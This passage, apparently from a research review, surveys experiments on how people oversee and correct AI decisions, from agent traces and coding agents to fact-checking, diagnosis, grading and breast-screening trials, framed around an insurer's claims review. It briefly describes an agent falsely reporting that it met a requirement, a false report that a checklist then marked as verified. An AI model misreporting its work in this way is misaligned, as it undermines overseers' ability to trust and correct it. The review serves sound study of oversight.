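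The researchers then built an interface around the list. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross and linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each checked four results with this interface and four with an ordinary trace, and half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the interface and 72.9% with the trace, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

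The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct results. Participants who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

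The design of the checklist may explain why it didn't help people catch more errors. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which made the mistake look verified. A checklist that checked each requirement against the original website might do better, but the researchers didn't test one in this experiment.

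People also read too much into automatic checks that pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence in the final solution, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When a defect made the checks fail, participants readily noticed a problem.

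After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice may account for part of the rise. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but a handler who has just caught a bad refusal may likewise not stay alert for long.

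### Which kinds of help preserved corrections

The table compares the effects on accuracy, or on the number of correct judgments, with those of no help or an ordinary trace.

| What people saw | Study | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 points | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Jain and colleagues | About +15 points | Significant fall |
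| Two candidate answers | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 points | No significant change |
| Three candidate answers | Shi and colleagues | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Split task, often pre-filled | Shi and colleagues | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |
| Checklist linked to a trace | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 24 of 24 judged correctly, up from 22 | 13 of 24 judged correctly, unchanged |

Help that leaves the verdict to the person has the best record, but the evidence comes from one fact-checking task, and only from sentences on which the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences alone. Combining its confident verdicts with those of evidence-assisted committees raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%, which left about 168 errors. The paper's figures imply that about 125 of those were in the sentences that no person reviewed. It is still unknown whether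 quotations would help people correct an AI that is confidently wrong, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing this.

The benefit of evidence may also shrink with practice. In a later round, Jain and colleagues' unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set of sentences. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer measurably helped, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. Claims handlers check files every day, so they may be more like these practised raters than like beginners.

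Most of the people in the question-answering experiments were not specialists, and Xu and colleagues caution that experts might give different results. Skill mattered in the coding experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Expertise probably helps a claims handler too, especially in knowing which parts of a policy the AI tends to misread.

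Errors were much more common in these experiments than in the insurer's files. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of Shi and colleagues' questions, and half the results in the final trace experiment were wrong. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work, but the researchers also chose cases that are hard to judge, and some real errors are easier to see. Many of the questions didn't involve reviewing a decision. People judged an AI's message, plan or actions in only about 1,200 of Shi and colleagues' questions.

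Oversight in practice also starts earlier than it does in most of these experiments. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it as it ran. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee browsing agents, in which the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them. An insurer might prevent more errors by barring the first-stage AI from refusing a claim until it has opened every document than it would catch with a better review screen.

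## Experiments on effort and deference when people receive AI advice

A handler who accepts an assistant's mistake may have stopped looking for evidence, or may have read the plumber's report and trusted the assistant over it. Easier checking and better pay could help with a lack of effort, but they would do little for a handler who has the right evidence and defers to the assistant anyway. In several experiments relevant to both problems, people often put in less effort when an AI seemed reliable, yet many also gave its advice too little weight. Most of these experiments tested how people take advice rather than how they check a decision.

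### A curve that shows who should decide

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) uses a single curve, V(x), to measure how people respond to an AI. V(x) is the share of statements people classify correctly when they see the AI's probability x that a statement is true. The AI has to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true.

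Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. At x = 0.9, for example, they would answer "true" and be right 90% of the time. The curve therefore gives a rule for each case:

let the AI decide if max{x, 1 − x} is greater than V(x); otherwise show x to a person

A perfect reasoner could always copy the AI, so their accuracy would never fall below max{x, 1 − x}. If people's accuracy falls below that, they are giving the AI too little weight.

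How much to tell people also depends on the shape of the curve V. If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), people do at least as well with exact probabilities as with vaguer ones. But if confident assessments discourage checking enough, V is no longer convex, and vaguer information can make people more accurate.

The method assumes that only the probability people see affects their accuracy. A displayed 70% must have the same effect whether the AI rated every case behind it at 70% or rated half at 50% and half at 90%. This is unlikely to hold if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In this experiment they mostly didn't, as unaided people's assessments correlated with the AI's at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. A claims handler and an AI assistant reading the same file would probably share more evidence, so an insurer would have to test the assumption before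 using the curve.

### Less effort, but too little deference

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities without web access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. The economic models predict this crowding out of effort.

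Yet people did not simply adopt the AI's answer. They were less accurate than the AI whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. In a later round, people who saw a probability of 24% classified 73% of the statements correctly, although answering "false" every time would have been right on about 76%. They spent less time gathering evidence but still relied too much on the evidence they had.

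People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. At x = 0.5, where following the AI would be no better than chance, they classified 62% of statements correctly. The overall averages hide this gain because people did worse than the AI where it was confident. People who saw the AI's assessments were right on 73.5% of all statements, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

The main problem was participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight participants gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The reduced effort also did little damage. When the AI was confident that a statement was false, participants' own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often if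 they could see the AI's assessment, but there was no measurable change across all statements.

### Sorting cases instead of sharing them

The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate five arrangements would be. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on about 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under each arrangement. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

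| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
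| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the AI's assessment of every case, and it more than halved the human time. Showing people the AI's assessments of the cases left to them made no significant difference.

This is because V(x) is nearly flat for middle values of x. When people worked unaided, the AI decided every statement it rated below about 39% or above 68%, and people knew only that 57% of the rest were true. Learning that the AI rated one of these at 45% or 60% would have told them very little. The AI's most useful assessments are its confident ones, but people no longer reviewed those statements.

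A statistical formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's was right on 75.3% of statements, also about the same as sorting. A more elaborate exchange between the person and the AI could therefore have added little accuracy on this task.

As with Shi and colleagues' routing rules, nobody reviews the errors the AI makes confidently. Sorting also depends on a reliable measure of confidence, which those rules lacked. The researchers had about 42,000 statements with known answers to calibrate GPT-4o, whereas an insurer knows the right answer for far fewer of its past claims.

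If the law requires a person to decide every case, the relevant comparison is between people's accuracy with and without the AI's assessment. Showing them the assessment raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, still slightly below the AI's own 73.3%.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

The researchers then used the 2024 curve to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best sorting rule would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would improve on full automation by 0.4 points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o.

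If a person had to decide every case after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points lower than Sol's alone. Underusing the AI reduces accuracy more as the AI improves, because more of its confident answers are right and people still reverse some of them.

No new participants took part, so these figures assume that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as they did on the ones GPT-4o was uncertain about. That may be too optimistic. Even when people couldn't see GPT-4o's assessments, they did somewhat better on the statements it was confident about, which suggests that people and GPT-4o found similar statements hard. The few statements that a stronger model is still uncertain about may therefore be hard for people too. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous official answer, so Sol's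 true accuracy is probably above 86.4%.

### Radiologists who discounted the AI

The fact-checkers were amateurs, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists, who received AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. Contextual information improved their performance, but AI predictions did not on average.

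The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they also treated it as independent of their own evidence. This correlation neglect, described earlier, can give the AI too much influence, so the two mistakes may partly cancel out in some cases but not in others. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the researchers recommend giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

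The fact-checking study compares the two groups using a model in which people add up the evidence on a log-odds scale:

log odds of final judgment = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from own evidence

If the evidence is independent and the two answers are equally likely at the start, a perfect reasoner sets both b and c to 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for the radiologists, and b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the fact-checkers.

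Suppose the AI puts the chance that a claim is valid at 90%, while the handler's own evidence alone puts it at 20%. A perfect reasoner would combine these into a 69% chance. A handler who weighted the two as the radiologists did would arrive at 35%, mainly from discounting the AI. One who weighted them as the fact-checkers did would arrive at 39%, mainly from overrating their own evidence. Both handlers would wrongly judge the claim to be probably invalid, but they would need different training.

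Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Two experiments on different tasks can't establish this. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) does offer some support for the importance of self-knowledge. It describes a *Management Science* study in which the biggest gains from AI came when workers understood their own strengths and limitations.

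### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known evidence that a good AI makes people careless comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the study, 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform each assessed 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The right answers were known because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills.

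Recruiters received either no AI help, perfect predictions, or recommendations that were right about 85% or about 75% of the time. Those with AI help knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The main analysis excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and covered 5,184 assessments.

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent more time on each application, opened more sections of it, and were less likely to follow the AI's recommendation than recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the more accurate AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, a much larger drop than they found when they showed fact-checkers an AI's assessments.

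The evidence that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI is much weaker. The difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that gave extra credit for being confidently right. For the decision to interview or not, Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the following accuracy figures from the paper's regression results:

| AI help | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
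|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

As Collins points out, the recruiters with the better AI would have done about ten percentage points better by following it every time. To end up at 74.4% accuracy, they must have reversed at least 12% of its correct recommendations. They deferred too little, even though they may have been less attentive than the other group. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that these recruiters made worse decisions than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found that AI help of any quality improved accuracy on average.

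The two groups' instructions also differed in wording, not just in the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had been performing "very well" and was right in the "vast majority" of cases, while the other read "well" and "large majority". Either difference could have changed how hard people worked. The study is still a working paper, which the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* dates to 2022, and no journal seems to have published it. It is reasonable evidence that people try less hard with a better AI, but it gives an insurer little reason to buy a worse one.

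### An AI that gradually failed

The recruiters knew how good their AI was, but in practice an AI can get worse without its users being told, for instance after a software fault or a change in the cases it receives. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice such a decline.

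The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its output to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

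Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, compared with 90% for the AI. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, and participants' accuracy fell to 58%. Since there were only two possible answers, they accepted 42% of its wrong outputs. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

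The same people therefore deferred too little at the start and too much at the end. In the first ten recordings, they must have reversed between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct outputs. Over the session, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but their trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common remedy for overreliance on AI is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such techniques, which they call cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance. Schlicker and colleagues expected the same effect. Half of their participants classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. The other half saw the AI's output first.

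Judging first did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The effect of judging first changed significantly over the session, but the size of the reversal is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and each stage only ten recordings.

The participants reached good judgments on their own, but the remedy didn't stop them from abandoning some of these after seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy before seeing the AI did not fall significantly over the session, and in the last three sets of recordings it was higher than their accuracy with the AI. Even so, their confidence in their first answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who believed the AI was 96% accurate took each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong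 rather than the AI.

The results may not contradict the 2021 finding. A technique can reduce overreliance on an AI with a steady error rate without protecting people from one that is getting worse. The size of the benefit may also depend on how accurate people think the AI is. But the experts in *EduPanel* also judged first, and planted errors swayed them about as often as correct outputs did. A first judgment seems to offer limited protection if the same person can then change it.

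An insurer could instead record the handler's first verdict and send any disagreement with the AI to a colleague. This looks promising because, in the heart-sound trial, the first answers were better than the final ones once the AI had deteriorated. But the trial didn't test this arrangement, and the handler would have to work through every file unaided, which would lose most of the saving from assistance.

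### Marks from a colleague or an algorithm

The source of a decision can also affect whether an expert corrects it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one asked participants to review a decision. Each teacher saw a pupil's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an algorithm. The teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

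The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they only needed to count them.

| Error in the original mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague | Average distance from the fair mark: algorithm |
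|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. In insurance, wrongly refusing a claim is the equivalent of giving a harsh mark, so claims handlers might be more reluctant to correct an AI when its mistakes hurt customers.

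However, the label explains only a small part of the problem. Teachers remained about 1.4 points from the fair mark even when they thought the mistaken mark came from a colleague, so hiding the source from reviewers would leave most of the error. Seeing a mark at all may have influenced the teachers more than knowing its source, but the experiment included no teachers who marked the work from scratch.

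Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, and gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. Each teacher also marked only one exercise and received no personal reward for accuracy. The only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey.

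### Paying people to work out their own answer

If people accept advice because checking is too much work, a bonus for independent work should change their behaviour. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which a rational person accepts advice even when their own answer would be slightly better. Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time alone, and the advice is right 75% of the time. They will take the advice if avoiding the work is worth more to them than 5% of the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer.

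In one experiment on bonuses, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose one themselves from 16 options. Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all with the same maximum payout.

| Pay for a correct answer | AI answer accepted outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
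|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for choosing it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for choosing it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. But many people who turned down the AI's answer then picked the same one from the list. The rate was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but participants also described doing it for the money. The bounty on corrections described earlier would avoid this problem, because copying the AI would earn nothing.

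The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images where people tend to do better than the AI. Accuracy on these images was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% without one. Holstein and colleagues report this gain and the one-point gain in overall accuracy as statistically significant. Yet the reported effects are only 0.25 and 0.09 standard deviations, and differences that small between groups of 60 people would not normally be significant. The drop in acceptance is large enough to be significant whichever test is used, but the gains in accuracy need replication.

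The targeted bonus also increased mental workload and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with the flat bonus. An insurer using such a scheme would have to give handlers more time or accept fewer reviews.

### When deference is too high or too low

In the recruiting and heart-sound experiments, people didn't adjust their reliance enough for differences in the AI's accuracy. They tended to defer too little to an AI that was better than they were and too much to one that had become worse. An insurer that installs a better first-stage AI might therefore see more false overrides at first, and its handlers may be slow to notice if that AI later deteriorates.

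Calling this too little deference assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but for the insurer a missed error costs $400 and a wrong reversal costs $100. Reversing a decision is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 20%, because one right reversal saves as much as four wrong ones cost. Some of the overrides that lowered accuracy in these experiments would have been sensible at those costs, and an insurer should base its rule for sorting cases on the cost of mistakes instead of accuracy.

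Sorting cases by calibrated confidence has the strongest support of the remedies tested here, because the researchers predicted its benefit and then confirmed it with new participants. It worked by keeping people away from cases where they would have underused the AI, so it does nothing about errors the AI makes with high confidence. Targeted pay reliably reduces unthinking acceptance, but it's unclear whether it improves decisions. Having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice has had mixed results. No experiment here found that training corrected how much weight people give the AI's judgment relative to their own.

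None of these remedies would reliably alert a single reviewer to a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting failures, because they can track outputs across many patients. An insurer could likewise compare the AI's refusal rate from week to week and have staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's decision. A rise in disagreements between staff and the AI across thousands of claims would be much easier to spot than a few odd refusals in one handler's queue.

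## Breast-screening trials that replaced one of two readers with AI

To keep its handlers' judgment independent of the AI, an insurer has to pay someone to decide files without it. Many European breast-screening programmes already pay for independent judgment on every case. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) separately (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

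A second reading adds an independent judgment. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a news report on British research, puts the gain at 4% to 13% more cancers than a single reading finds. In a programme whose two readers find five cancers per 1,000 women, that is one extra cancer for every 1,700 to 5,200 second readings.

Screening is therefore the closest real test of cheaper review. When AI replaces one of the two readers, researchers can count the cancers found, the healthy women recalled and, later, the cancers missed. Screening differs from claims review in that the radiologist reads the images directly and the AI is only an assistant or a second judge.

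### Early software that marked suspicious areas

The first attempts to replace one of the two readers used computer-aided detection (CAD), the kind of marking software that Strigini and colleagues analysed. Britain's CADET II trial compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues report in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) that two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. One reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, and two readers recalled 3.4%. NEJM Clinician gives the number of women in the main comparison as 28,204, so the difference is about 140 recalls.

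The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Of the 227 cancers that at least one method found, both methods found 170, only the two readers found 29, and only the reader with CAD found 28. These figures leave out cancers that both methods missed. If the misses had been unrelated, there would have been only about five such cancers, but the true number was probably higher, because a faint cancer is hard for anyone to see on the same film. In Germany, two readers detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

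American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they used computer-aided detection (CAD) to assist that radiologist instead of replacing a second reader. At seven facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and biopsies rose by 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this rise could easily be due to chance because only 156 cancers occurred among the women screened there with CAD.

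CAD spread anyway. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD, and CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy.

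Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup in which many radiologists seldom worked without CAD. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. This is the omission error that Skitka saw in the simulated cockpit, where people assumed nothing was wrong because the machine had not alerted them.

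### One reader for most women in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a much newer system in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

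Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. The researchers wanted the scores to influence readers and called this a "beneficial bias". A low score was meant to discourage needless recalls, and a high score to make readers look harder. The trial removed most second readings and deliberately gave up some of the first reader's independence.

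The table combines these results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

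| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure but does not show that it was better.

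Finding 76 more cancers at screening led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be due to chance, and the rest were probably cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening or that would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. Earlier detection is still valuable, and most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. The trial found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive growths that are most likely to be harmless.

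Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the highest-risk group, so they did not simply follow the AI. Recalling all of them would have meant further tests for about 400 more women.

The trial reduced the number of readings by 44%, but the saving in working time was probably smaller. Most of the readings it removed were second readings of low-risk images, which are likely to be the quickest. In the German study, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over examinations that the AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds over those it had left unlabelled.

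### Two readers with a safety net in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study kept both human readers. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI labelled about 57% of examinations "normal", and radiologists could see this label before reading. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist read the images first, and a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist had found nothing suspicious.

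After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some used it to read the "normal" cases and then switched to other software for harder ones. The researchers adjusted for this and tested the result in several ways, but some of them work for the company that sells the AI.

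PRAIM provides a rare estimate of how many cancers radiologists catch that the AI would have missed. Among 154,891 examinations that the AI labelled normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, about 1% of all the cancers found in that group. If both readers spent the average of 39 seconds on each examination, finding each of those 20 cancers took about 170 hours of reading. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the gain in cancers found would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading.

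The AI's "normal" label may have reduced the number of cancers radiologists found. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had labelled normal without showing them the label. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. At the higher rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. However, the numbers are small and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists with AI also recalled a slightly larger share of the "normal" examinations, which is hard to explain by inattention. Even if the label caused the whole difference, the 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 that the safety net helped to find.

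### Other ways to replace a reader

An AI can replace one reader without influencing the other. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The gain was larger in MASAI, where radiologists saw the AI's scores, but the two studies used different software, so comparing them can't establish whether seeing the scores helped.

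A Spanish trial went further and removed human readers from most cases. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared two reading methods on the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, AI cleared low-risk examinations without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the summary on cancer.fr (2026), the second method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate.

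| Study | Human readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues (CADET II) | One, with older CAD | −1% | +15% | About half |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One, unable to see the AI's result | +4% | −4% | About half |
| Hernström and colleagues (MASAI) | One, or two for high-risk cases | +29% | +8%, not significant | 44% |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Two | +18% | −3%, not significant | None |
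| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | None for low-risk cases, two for the rest | +15% | +15% | 64% |

The changes are relative to standard double reading in each study. They don't rank the methods, because the countries, software and recall habits differed.

When an independent AI and a radiologist disagree, someone still has to settle the case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this arrangement on past examinations of 50,000 British women, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. Replacing the second reader with AI gave results no worse than double reading, within a 5% margin. The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it when it had correctly flagged some women whose cancers came to light later. The formula for two judges does not account for such errors, because in it a senior colleague always settles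 disagreements correctly.

England is now testing replacing a reader with AI on a much larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million EDITH trial is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI will replace the second human reader at 30 sites.

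### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

These results are much more encouraging than the results when researchers deliberately give radiologists bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

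Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misjudged without help.

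Dratsch and colleagues made wrong advice common and measured its effect separately, whereas screening trials count all cases together. Like Shi and colleagues' raters, radiologists could follow some bad advice and still do better overall. Dratsch's participants also saw the AI's answer while choosing their own, but the screening procedures gave radiologists more chance to judge for themselves. Swedish radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks, and the German safety net appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

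### Why newer AI did better than CAD

Much of the improvement probably comes from fewer false alarms. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, at best, CAD might reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so radiologists had little reason to take any one mark seriously. In PRAIM, about 1 in 11 safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis.

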